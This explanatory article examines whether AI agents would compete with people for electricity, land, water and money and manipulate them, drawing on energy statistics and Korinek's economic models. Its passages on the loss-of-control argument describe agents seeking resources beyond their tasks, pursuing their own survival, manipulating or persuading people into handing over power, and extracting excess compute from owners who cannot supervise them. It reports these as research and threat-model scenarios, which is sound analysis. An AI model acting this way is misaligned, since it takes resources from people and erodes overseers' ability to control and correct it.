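# Would AI systems compete with people for resources and manipulate them?

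## What is the argument that AI systems would compete with people for resources?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need computer chips, electricity, buildings, land and money. People need most of these too. As AI systems take on more work with less supervision, some researchers and economists have asked whether they could compete with people for these resources, and whether they would steer human behaviour to get them. This is part of a wider debate about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised that worry long ago (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

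In this debate, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs, spending money or writing to people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents by their ability to act from earlier systems that only produced text or images, and reports that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025. A goal here is whatever outcome the agent's behaviour steadily pushes towards. Compute is the processing capacity an AI system runs on, supplied by chips and electricity. A resource need is what a system must have to keep running or to reach its goal. The term doesn't imply feeling or desire. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) traces such needs to the agent's objective function, the mathematical description of what it optimises.

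An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. This can happen without malice. The safety report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

### The argument in six steps

Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

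1. AI agents need resources: compute, electricity, land, and money to pay for them.
2. They will seek more resources than they start with, since more resources help with almost any goal.
3. People need some of the same resources.
4. The agents will be faster than people and, sooner or later, more capable.
5. Influencing people is a cheap way for a system without a body to get things done.
6. So people will lose resources, or control over the AI systems, or both.

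Steps 1 to 3 establish only a conflict of interest, like that between a steelworks and a town that draw water from the same river. An AI system's superior speed and ability would affect who wins, and influence over people would let a system without a body act on the physical world.

AI systems could compete with people for resources without being hostile to them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. The two could settle on red cubes. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, they are probably in conflict.

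Each step is also a matter of degree, which the numbered form doesn't show. The conclusion depends on how much more agents would seek, how far their needs overlap with human ones, and how big their advantage is. It follows only if these are large enough when combined.

### Whose demand is it?

"AI demand for resources" can mean three different things, and people often run them together.

A company that builds a data centre buys chips and power because it expects customers to pay for the output. The AI model running there does not seek anything, so if a nearby town loses out on electricity, it loses out to other people, namely the company and its customers. Yang and Zhai extend the point to agents, arguing that as long as agents serve their owners, conflicts between agents reflect conflicts between the owners' interests. They mention users who have an agent polish a CV for a scarce job or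 try to get tickets for a popular event.

An agent can also acquire resources for a task that someone gave it. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), the company Andon Labs signed a lease on a café in Stockholm and told an agent called Mona to run it, with a budget and full authority over operations. Running a café requires this kind of spending. It becomes a problem if such an agent gathers more than the job requires, such as spare cash or access to accounts it has no use for, and an observer could mistake this for diligence. Researchers use the term power-seeking for acquiring resources, influence or freedom from oversight beyond what the assigned task requires.

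An AI agent might also acquire resources for its own ends. Yang and Zhai contrast two designs. In the first, the agent is its owner's property, and the owner switches it on, supplies its energy, maintains it and eventually retires it. In the second, the agent's goal is survival. It would secure its own energy, hold its own resources, perhaps form organisations with other such agents, and compete with people as one species competes with another. To show how an agent's interests might differ from a person's, they use the example of deciding whether to clear a green space for a large charging station. An agent does not breathe, so it has no stake in the air quality, but more charging points would let it operate more freely in the area. Its decision would depend on what its designers had it optimise.

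Yang and Zhai expect survival-driven designs to stay uncommon because they have little economic use and carry considerable risk. That is a good reason to think few people would build one on purpose, but it is less reassuring about misaligned agents, whose goals nobody chose.

Conflict could therefore arise in three ways, and someone can accept any one of these arguments while rejecting the other two. First, companies could outbid people for power or land, even if no AI system had goals of its own. The economist Anton Korinek also looks at competition within the economy, but counts the machines themselves as participants. The Darden School of Business explains in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that Korinek's framework treats both people and AI agents as entities that have goals and use up scarce resources. Second, AI agents could compete with people because of the agents' own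 goals. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, including acquiring resources. Third, if the AI systems that gather more resources also last longer and spread further, they will come to dominate through selection. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put forward a version of this argument.

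### What speed adds

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the original code. It takes skilled people a long time, so it is a useful test of working speed. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine AI models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and scored everyone's understanding on the same seven-point scale. The three best agents averaged 10.5 minutes on one program and 11.1 on the other, while the ten best people on each program took 75.0 and 46.6 minutes. The agents were about 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast, and their understanding was roughly level with people's on one program and slightly better on the other.

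Doria and colleagues picked the human group by understanding gained per unit of time, so it was, if anything, a hard one to beat on time. But the programs were compact, and the other six models did much less well (two of them scored zero on one program in every run). Two short tasks cannot establish whether the best agents would keep up this pace over longer work. If they did, one of them running day and night would do roughly 13 to 22 of a top analyst's eight-hour days of work every 24 hours.

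Speed matters to the argument about resources mostly because it makes oversight harder. A manager who reviews an agent's purchases once a week has far more decisions to check than a human employee would have made, and fewer chances to step in along the way. Speed also helps an agent get resources that go to whoever acts first, such as an underpriced plot of land or a block of cheap electricity. It helps much less where the delay is physical, since a faster planner still has to wait for a power station to be built. Grace makes a similar point about science, which might advance quickly where thinking was the bottleneck but would not in a field like medicine.

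### What a sceptic can deny

Hardly anyone disputes that AI agents need resources. A sceptic about step 1 says that an agent's owner, not the agent, competes for them. Delivery vans need fuel, but the firm that runs them competes for it. The same is true of an agent as long as its owner pays its electricity bill and can stop paying it.

Step 2, that agents will seek more, has drawn more criticism. Grace grants that a system that always maximises one fixed measure would, for many such measures, have reason to control practically everything. But useful systems may not work like that. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules that tidies a house reliably and never looks for strange new ways to do it. Goals can also be short-term. In Grace's example, a player intent on winning a chess game against the clock has no reason to break off and raise money for chess lessons. Taking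 things also has downsides. Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but the downsides are so great that the idea is laughable. They might be much smaller for AI agents. The argument depends on how much smaller, which is an empirical question.

The overlap in step 3 is partial. People and AI systems both need electricity, land, water and money, but they don't compete for wheat or most of what goes into a server. The supply of some of these shared resources can grow. Sceptics expect it to keep up with demand, while people who accept the argument doubt that it can keep up with demand from machines for long.

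Grace doubts that greater capability (step 4) is decisive. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from what a society has accumulated and from a person's place in it. An AI agent would have those advantages only as far as people let it. It might have no legal rights, hold no property, and earn money only for its owner. It would also compete with people who have AI tools of their own, which narrows the gap. But Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so these limits may delay the outcome more than they change it.

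Step 5 concerns influence. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, and manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that algorithms already manipulate people, including how they vote. AI systems can also influence people by paying them. On RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, AI agents hire people for physical jobs. The site had more than 11,000 job ads when Semafor published *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, and one agent that was helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer after it detected that supplies were low. More than 776,000 people have signed up by the platform's own count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). But the hiring agent usually works for a company or a developer, so most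 of this is spending on assigned tasks. Signing up also doesn't guarantee work. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

AI agents also have authority over some workers. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, at first forgot the policy it had written itself, but then dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that humans reviewed it and carried it out. A sceptic would say that people gave Luna this authority and can take it back. Grace also suggests that people would soon become resistant to much better advertising, but takes seriously the risk that very persuasive systems could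 talk people into handing them power.

Grace's broadest objection is that the same reasoning would count against corporations. They pursue goals that differ from those of people at large, seek power, and can do far more than any individual. They cause real problems, but people have mostly kept those problems under control. Anyone who expects worse from AI systems has to identify a relevant difference. Possible differences include speed and the fact that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from inside. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues attribute experts' disagreement over loss of control to differing views about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

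One much older reply accepts that machines will become dominant but denies that people will suffer for it. The English writer Samuel Butler made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would still depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. The kindness would last only as long as this dependence, which Butler saw could end once machines were able to reproduce without help. Machines would also be treating people as owners treat their animals, so people in Butler's future live comfortably but have lost control, which is one of the outcomes in step 6.

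Butler was uneasy about it too. He ended the letter, perhaps in jest, with a call to destroy every machine at once. Nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon*, a speaker warns against people who use the same reasoning to accept a life as domestic animals. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Turing cited *Erewhon* the one time he wrote about machines taking control.

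## Do data centres already compete with people for power, water and money?

Present-day figures can show whether companies already outbid people for power and other inputs. They bear on steps 1 and 3 of the argument, which cover what AI agents need and how far people need the same things. They can't show that any AI system wants electricity, because a data centre draws current in the same way whether it runs a payroll program or an agent looking for more servers.

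### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, and projects 950 TWh by 2030. In November 2026 the agency's annual World Energy Outlook raised the 2030 projection to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The whole world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of electricity use that year, and their share would rise to about 3% in 2030.

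The November number comes from the Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that this scenario includes policies governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume governments will keep every pledge.

Much of this electricity has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also run websites, video streaming and bank records. But the IEA expects AI's share to grow. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. These forecasts also imply an upper limit on AI's present share. If AI-focused centres now use *A* TWh, tripling adds 2*A*. The April projection has all data centres together adding 465 TWh, so unless the other centres' consumption falls, *A* is at most about 230, a little under half of the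 current total. AI's share of the growth is expected to be larger. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, reports that more than three quarters of the 120 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity expected by 2030 will power servers built for AI.

Short chatbot questions use little electricity. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Energy per AI task has also fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. But people increasingly use AI for video generation, long reasoning and agents, which are the systems the wider argument is about. These uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

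### Household bills

US electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025, after years of roughly keeping pace with it. E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* presents this figure, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as a possible warning sign about data centres. The research firm Rhodium Group also thinks data centres are forcing major spending on the grid, but it points to gas exports, armed conflict, supply-chain trouble, the early end of tax credits and higher interest rates as well. Prices in 2026 are even harder to interpret because war in the Middle East disrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and, the IEA reports, made electricity more expensive to generate in many regions.

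A new data centre could raise its neighbours' electricity bills by adding to demand in the wholesale market. In such a market, the grid operator ranks power stations' offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them in order until supply meets demand. The last offer accepted sets the price for all of them. A large new customer makes the operator accept more expensive offers, which raises the price for everyone who buys in that market. Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay power stations to be available when demand peaks, and extra demand raises those prices too.

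Data centres have competed with people for power in PJM, the electricity market that covers much of the US Mid-Atlantic. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, the consultants Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared PJM's capacity auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26. They attribute about half of the price increase to growth in demand, mainly from data centres, and the rest to causes such as new market rules and power stations closing.

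That admission is notable because the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded their report and reviewed it before publication. Overall, they favour the industry's case. They find no evidence that other customers have subsidised data centres in the past, and in one study of Amazon sites, each site paid an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. They also cite a comparison of US states in which Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand and the smallest price rises, while prices rose most in California and New York, where demand fell. Charles River Associates, another consultancy, also concludes that data centres have generally not raised retail prices, except in parts of PJM.

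The comparison of states is weak evidence because developers prefer places where power is cheap and plentiful. Fast growth and low prices would therefore go together even if each new data centre pushed prices up a little. Beer and colleagues concede that many of the studies they reviewed are correlational, and they mention a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average price increase in some counties after a first data centre arrived.

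Even if a household pays only what it costs to serve and doesn't subsidise data centres, its bill can rise because data centres bid up the price of power. Beer and colleagues describe this effect themselves and compare it to a housing market in which demand outruns supply. So in PJM there is good evidence that data centres and households compete for power in the ordinary economic sense. Elsewhere in the United States the evidence is thin, and some of it points the other way.

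### Grid connections, memory chips and capital

Electricity for data centres has to be delivered as well as generated. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA counts 93 large "AI factories", data centres designed specifically for AI, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Great Britain's peak demand is about the same. According to O'Sullivan, a data centre takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. In several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak.

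The IEA expects some planned data centres never to be built, and says that data centres often start with a larger grid connection than they need. An oversized request can still hold up a factory or a housing estate that wants to connect to the same substation. Some US developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity from gas on site. To do this reliably, they must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand. They also need gas turbines, as do utilities that want to build power stations for everyone else, and turbine orders rose 70% in 2025.

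There is less doubt that AI competes with people for memory chips. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. The IEA reports a shortage of this memory that will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers make the stacks from the same basic type of memory that goes into phones and laptops, so they can't use the production capacity they move to AI for consumer devices. How much laptop buyers pay depends on how fast manufacturers can add factories.

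The biggest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas. They can't fund all of it themselves, so they borrow from investors who could have lent to someone else. But some of the money buys things that other people can use too, such as batteries that help steady the grid.

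### Water, and the votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election site Ballotpedia. The measures were in 10 states, according to a count by the broadcaster CNBC quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support for them, including four proposals to rezone residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

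Voters in these places worry about electricity and water demand, the amount of land used, noise, and pressure on local grids, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Noise is a nuisance rather than competition for a scarce resource, but the other worries match the argument's third step fairly well.

Forty out of 41 probably exaggerates the strength of national feeling. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, and nine of the 40 were non-binding. But Trapnell cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, and most of them had no measure to vote on.

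Under one of the approved measures, any development in Grove City, Ohio, now needs voters' approval if it would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or use more than 500,000 gallons (1.9 million litres) of water a day. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, and each litre that evaporates carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A data centre that removed all its heat this way would reach the water threshold at a power of about 53 megawatts, using roughly as much water as 6,000 Americans use at home.

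The same arithmetic for all the world's data centres in 2025 gives about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water a year. People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water annually, so data centres account for roughly 0.02 per cent. This estimate is rough, because many sites use less by recirculating water or cooling with air, while the power stations that supply them evaporate more. No plausible correction makes data centres a large user of the world's water, though they can be a large user of one town's water. AI's share of that local use depends on what the servers there are doing.

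The voters were competing against companies and landowners, and won. But a developer who loses in one town can try the next, so local bans may move the demand without reducing it much.

### If the growth continued

An increase from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years means that consumption grows each year by

$$\left(\frac{1000}{485}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 15.6\%.$$

At that rate, data centres would use as much electricity as the whole world used in 2025 after

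$$\frac{\ln(28{,}600/485)}{\ln(1.156)} \approx 28 \text{ years},$$

which is to say in about 2053. The starting point hardly matters. If data centres had used only half as much in 2025, the same growth rate would get them there less than five years later. This is why a share of 1.7% is not very reassuring by itself.

The calculation should not be read as a forecast, because it takes a growth rate from one measurement and one projection, five years apart, and extends it over nearly three decades. It leaves out everything that would slow growth, such as rising power prices, investors who want a return, better chips, and voters like those in Ohio. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's forecast that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6% a year until 2030. If both rates held, data centres would be using all of the world's electricity by about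 2062, which is absurd because the factories that make their chips need electricity too.

A physical limit exists, but it is a long way off. The figures below are approximate average powers, except the chip's, which is for full load.

| | Power |
|---|---|
| One human body | 100 watts |
| One Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022 | 700 watts |
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 GW |
| All data centres, 2030 (projected) | 114 GW |
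| The bodies of everyone alive | 800 GW |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3,300 GW |
| All human energy use, including fuel | 20,000 GW |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 170,000,000 GW |

One such chip at full load uses as much power as seven human bodies, and newer chips use more. But human energy use averages about 2,400 watts per person, most of it for purposes other than food, such as heating, transport and industry. AI could reduce the energy available for these uses well before anybody went hungry.

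Sunlight delivers about as much energy to Earth in an hour as people use in a year. A solar farm in a sunny place yields about 8 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so farms covering an area the size of Connecticut could supply all the data centres projected for 2030. Matching the world's electricity use would take an area nearly the size of California. Today's shortages therefore come from the years it takes to build power lines, substations, turbines and memory factories, not from a lack of energy on Earth. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at 15.6% a year, in a little over a century they would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and their waste heat would be a serious problem long before that.

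### Can supply keep up?

The usual reply is that people can build more, and for electricity the global forecasts support this. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year until 2030, with solar alone adding over 600 TWh. Data centres' demand would grow by about 100 TWh a year, so one year's growth in solar output would cover nearly six years' growth in data centre demand.

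However, other people want that electricity too. Down To Earth reports a forecast that world demand will rise by about 1,100 TWh a year as factories and cars switch to electricity and more homes get air conditioning. That is more than the entire increase in renewables. Data centres account for roughly a tenth of the rise in demand, but they are concentrated in a few places and their operators want power quickly. Households whose local substation is full get no help from a new solar farm in another country.

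According to the IEA, steady extra demand can make power cheaper when a grid has spare capacity, because it spreads the grid's fixed costs over more electricity sales. Where supply is tight, new demand forces new investment and can raise prices. Regulators also have some influence over who pays. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 special tariffs for very large customers since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026, with terms such as minimum monthly payments and exit fees. Most are too recent for anyone to know how well they protect households.

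AI might also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as tuning industrial processes, could save 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035 if companies overcame the obstacles to adopting them. That is more than three times what data centres would use in 2030. But the agency also thinks that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving.

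Over the next few years, electricity supply can probably keep up with AI globally, while people on crowded grids like PJM pay more until new lines and power stations are built. Growing supply is a less secure answer over decades, because it helps people only if they can still afford the power, and machines that earned more from each kilowatt-hour could outbid them.

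## Would markets leave people enough if machines could outbid them?

How much people can bid for land and electricity depends on their wages and property, and most people live mainly on wages. Those wages could fall if AI systems did the same work more cheaply.

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) presents a simple model of this situation. In the model, people and machines both absorb resources (such as food for people and electricity for servers), supply labour, and grow in number if they get more than they need to maintain themselves. Textbook economics instead treats people as consumers and machines as objects that firms invest in. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until the food supply stops it.

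### Korinek's model

In the simplest version, a single good maintains both people and machines. Total output of this good is

$$Y = T^{\alpha}\,(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}$$

where

- $Y$ is output per period;
- $T$ is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy (called land from here on);
- $L_h$ and $L_m$ are the numbers of people and machines;
- $A_h$ and $A_m$ are the amounts of work that one person and one machine do;
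- $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to the owners of the land in a competitive market.

The equation adds human and machine work together, so they are perfect substitutes. If $A_m$ is four times $A_h$, an employer is indifferent between one machine and four people.

The subsistence level is the amount of output needed to maintain one person ($s_h$) or one machine ($s_m$). A population grows when it absorbs more than this per head and shrinks when it absorbs less. The populations $L_h$ and $L_m$ stop changing when every person and machine is at subsistence and no output is left over, so that $s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y$.

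Many combinations of people and machines satisfy this condition. Korinek's frontier consists of the efficient ones, where the economy could support more of one only by having fewer of the other. It runs from the largest possible human population to the largest possible machine population. An economy's position on the frontier depends on who owns the land.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Let $\alpha = 1/2$ and let $T$, $A_h$, $s_h$ and $s_m$ all equal 1. Without machines, $L_h = \sqrt{L_h}$, so the human population is 1 unit (say, 1 billion people). Half of its income comes from wages and half from land rent.

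Now suppose that each machine does the work of four people and that people own everything. They will add machines as long as one more produces at least what it absorbs. The extra output from one more machine is

$$\frac{A_m}{2\sqrt{L_h + A_m L_m}} = \frac{4}{2\sqrt{L_h + 4L_m}},$$

which falls to 1, the machine's subsistence level, when $L_h + 4L_m = 4$. Output is then $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so $L_h + L_m = 2$. Solving the two equations gives 4/3 people and 2/3 machines. A person does a quarter of a machine's work and gets a quarter of its pay, which is 1/4 of subsistence. Wages come to only 1/3 for the whole human population, which lives mostly on its land rent of 1.

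The same method gives the other rows of this table, where the wage is a fraction of human subsistence.

| Work one machine does | Land that people own | People | Machines | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no machines) | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 100% | 25.3 | 24.7 | 1/100 |
| 100 | 50% | 18.9 | 56.2 | 1/150 |
| 100 | about 2% | 1 | 98 | 1/198 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 | 1/200 |

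With machines that do the work of 100 people, the wage is 1/100 of subsistence, yet humans who own the land could still support about 25 people. If the population stayed at 1, which is closer to how rich countries behave, its income would be about 25 times subsistence. But if machines held all the land, nobody would survive. People's ability to work is the same in both cases and makes almost no difference to the outcome, which depends on who owns the land.

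With machines this productive, though, people need to own only about 2% of the land to support as many people as all of it did before. With the weaker machines ($A_m = 4$), they would need to own about 56%.

The table's figures also apply only if rent reaches everyone. A person who owned no land would have to live on 1/100 of subsistence, even in the row where people own everything.

### Three conditions for survival

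Korinek then returns to a more general economy, with many goods, and assumes that machines keep getting more productive. Human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

1. People keep everything beyond the machines' own subsistence, so that machines have no effective property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
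3. Human labour is essential for making at least one good that machines cannot do without.

The first condition roughly describes the law today. In the worked example it saves people, but their wages keep falling as machines improve. The condition is also stricter than necessary. People who keep a fixed share of the land can always withdraw and work it themselves, as they would have before machines existed, so their numbers can't fall to zero. In the example, once people own only a small share, the number they can sustain is roughly that share times $A_m/2$. That number falls only if their share shrinks faster than the machines improve.

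The second condition already fails for electricity and land, which data centres also use. It may hold for some other resources, such as soil fertility, which servers don't need. But growing and transporting food takes energy, so even goods that machines never consume become more expensive when machines bid up the price of energy. Machines that ran on their own solar panels in a desert would compete with people much less, at least until the good sites ran out.

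The third condition holds for now, because people build chip factories, string power lines and replace failed servers. Samuel Butler thought this dependence would keep machines kind. But human labour is essential to a job only if robots can't do it at all, even badly. And a shortage of electricians would raise electricians' pay but do little for people who can't do the work. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects that AI systems and robots could eventually substitute for both mental and physical labour. If that is right, the condition is temporary, though nobody knows how long it will last.

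### Would people always have paid work?

Many economists would object that people don't need to be better than machines at anything to earn money from them. The objection rests on comparative advantage, an idea associated with the English economist David Ricardo. Whether both sides can gain from trade depends on how much of one thing each gives up to make another.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If the person cooks and trades each meal for three reports, both gain. Some trade like this is possible with any numbers, unless the two sides' trade-offs are identical.

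Comparative advantage guarantees that people who trade with the machines can do at least as well as they would using only their own labour and property, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine costs $1 an hour to run and cooks a meal with 5 cents of machine time, nobody will pay a person more than 5 cents for the same meal. Someone who cooks one meal an hour then earns at most 5 cents an hour. That is more than nothing, but it isn't enough to live on if staying alive costs $1 for every hour worked.

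The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for people without property. Someone with a field can turn down a bad wage and grow potatoes, but for someone with no land or other property to fall back on, "no worse off than without trade" may mean starving.

The argument is stronger if machines are scarce, because an hour of machine time would then sell for far more than it costs to run. At $1,000 an hour, the same cook could earn up to $50. So human wages could stay high as long as machine time is expensive, perhaps because chips are in short supply. But high prices also encourage companies to build more chips, which pushes the price back towards cost. If land or energy were the bottleneck instead, the cook would have to pay more for those too. A shortage of something that only machines need would help human wages while it lasted, but it is hard to see why it would last once machines can help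 build chip factories.

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, gives the example of horses, which lived alongside people to the benefit of both until tractors made them useless on farms. There was presumably still some task at which a horse compared least badly with a tractor, but the work was worth less than the hay the horse ate. Unlike horses, people own the farms, which is one more reason to look at property rather than jobs.

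Some work is valued because a person does it. Many people would rather have a human nurse, priest or football team, and Korinek's equation leaves out this preference by treating human and machine work as interchangeable. Such jobs could pay well even if machines were cheap. But the money would come from other people, so these jobs would spread human income around without adding to it. They would be most useful if a few people owned nearly everything and wanted other people to serve them.

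The record so far supports optimism. Korinek notes that living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, and attributes this to labour becoming the scarce input. Machines and factories multiplied, but workers couldn't, so their wages rose. *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) describes two possible futures. In the first, AI is another wave of automation, painful for some workers in the short run but nothing special in the long run. In the second, AI replaces people at thinking, the last thing at which they have a comparative advantage over machines, and human labour becomes redundant.

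We may not be able to tell from wages in time which reading is correct. Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy in which AI takes over all human work within 5 to 20 years. Output grew more than tenfold in 20 years. Total labour income rose at first, then fell to almost nothing, while wages kept rising in the business-as-usual scenario. Good pay during the first years of automation would therefore fit either outcome.

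### How machines could come to own things

If ownership decides the outcome, it matters how people could lose what they own. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists ways this could happen, both within property law and outside it.

Machines could acquire resources legally if somebody gave them an initial endowment, or if they were more productive or more patient than people. Patience matters because land is worth more to a buyer who can wait for the returns. Suppose that people in the worked example sold 5% of their remaining land each year to pay for things they wanted now. They would go from owning all the land to owning 2% of it in about 76 years, without anyone breaking a law or making a trade they didn't want.

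To outbid people, AI systems would have to be able to hold property, and there is a practical case for letting them. In the December 2025 revision of *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh discuss who should be liable when an AI agent breaks a contract. One option is to make a registered person or company answer for everything the agent does, but the law rarely holds people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent. Another is to give the agent legal personhood, as corporations have. People could then sue the agent itself, but this would be useful only if it had assets in its own name for a court to seize. AI agents might therefore first come to own property through a reform meant to protect the people who deal with them.

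Korinek mentions three ways machines could gain resources outside property law: force, computer viruses, and rents extracted through superior intelligence. The rents are perhaps the most likely in the near term, because they don't require theft. Just as a manager whom shareholders can't supervise may end up with a bigger office and a corporate jet, an AI agent that its owner can't supervise may use more compute than its job requires. The owner still has legal title to everything but no longer receives all of the output.

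Legal ownership and benefit can also differ in the other direction. Korinek points out that when people take everything above the machines' subsistence, one could describe the machines as property or as "emancipated but broke". The model gives the same result either way because it depends on who absorbs the output, not on the machines' legal status.

Korinek told the Darden School of Business that an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible. He calls it a fallacy that firms' need for customers, and customers' need for wages, would keep this from going very far. In the last row of the table, 100 machines produce 100 units of output and use all of it. A mining company could sell copper to a chip maker, which sells chips to a data centre, which sells computing to the mining company. Each firm would have paying customers even though none of them made anything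 for people to consume.

Part of the present economy already works this way. Korinek classifies US spending in 2018 by what it maintained, counting $13.9 trillion of consumption as absorbed by people and $3.6 trillion of investment as absorbed by machines. The investment figure shows that a business can have a full order book without selling anything to consumers. It isn't evidence that machines operate for their own benefit, since firms make these investments, which include houses, ultimately to serve people.

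Ordinary economic theory would not count a machine-only economy as a malfunction either. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics holds that, under strong assumptions, a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that this depends on who counts as "someone". If machines count, an economy without people passes the test, because feeding a person at a machine's expense would make the machine worse off. The same economy's output is wasted if only people count, but even then the theorem doesn't protect people without property, because feeding them would mean taking something from someone else.

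Korinek suggests three remedies. A government could pay everyone a subsistence income. It could give people restricted property rights, a "human reservation". If the restriction were a ban on selling, this would prevent the gradual sale described above. Or it could steer technology towards machines that make human work more valuable. This last remedy helps only while human work still has some value.

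### When owners can't see what they own

In Korinek's model, people who own everything are safe, but *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity and still end up with nothing.

In the model, each firm runs one machine, which consists of hardware and the software that controls it. People decide how much electricity the machine gets, so they can always unplug it, but they can't change the software. The software determines how the machine divides its output. The machine first makes $h$ copies of itself, including the software, and then uses its remaining capacity to make goods for people. In an efficient economy, $h = 1$, so each machine replaces itself once and uses the rest of its capacity to make goods for people.

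Now a copying error produces a few machines with $h$ slightly above 1. What happens next depends on what buyers can see.

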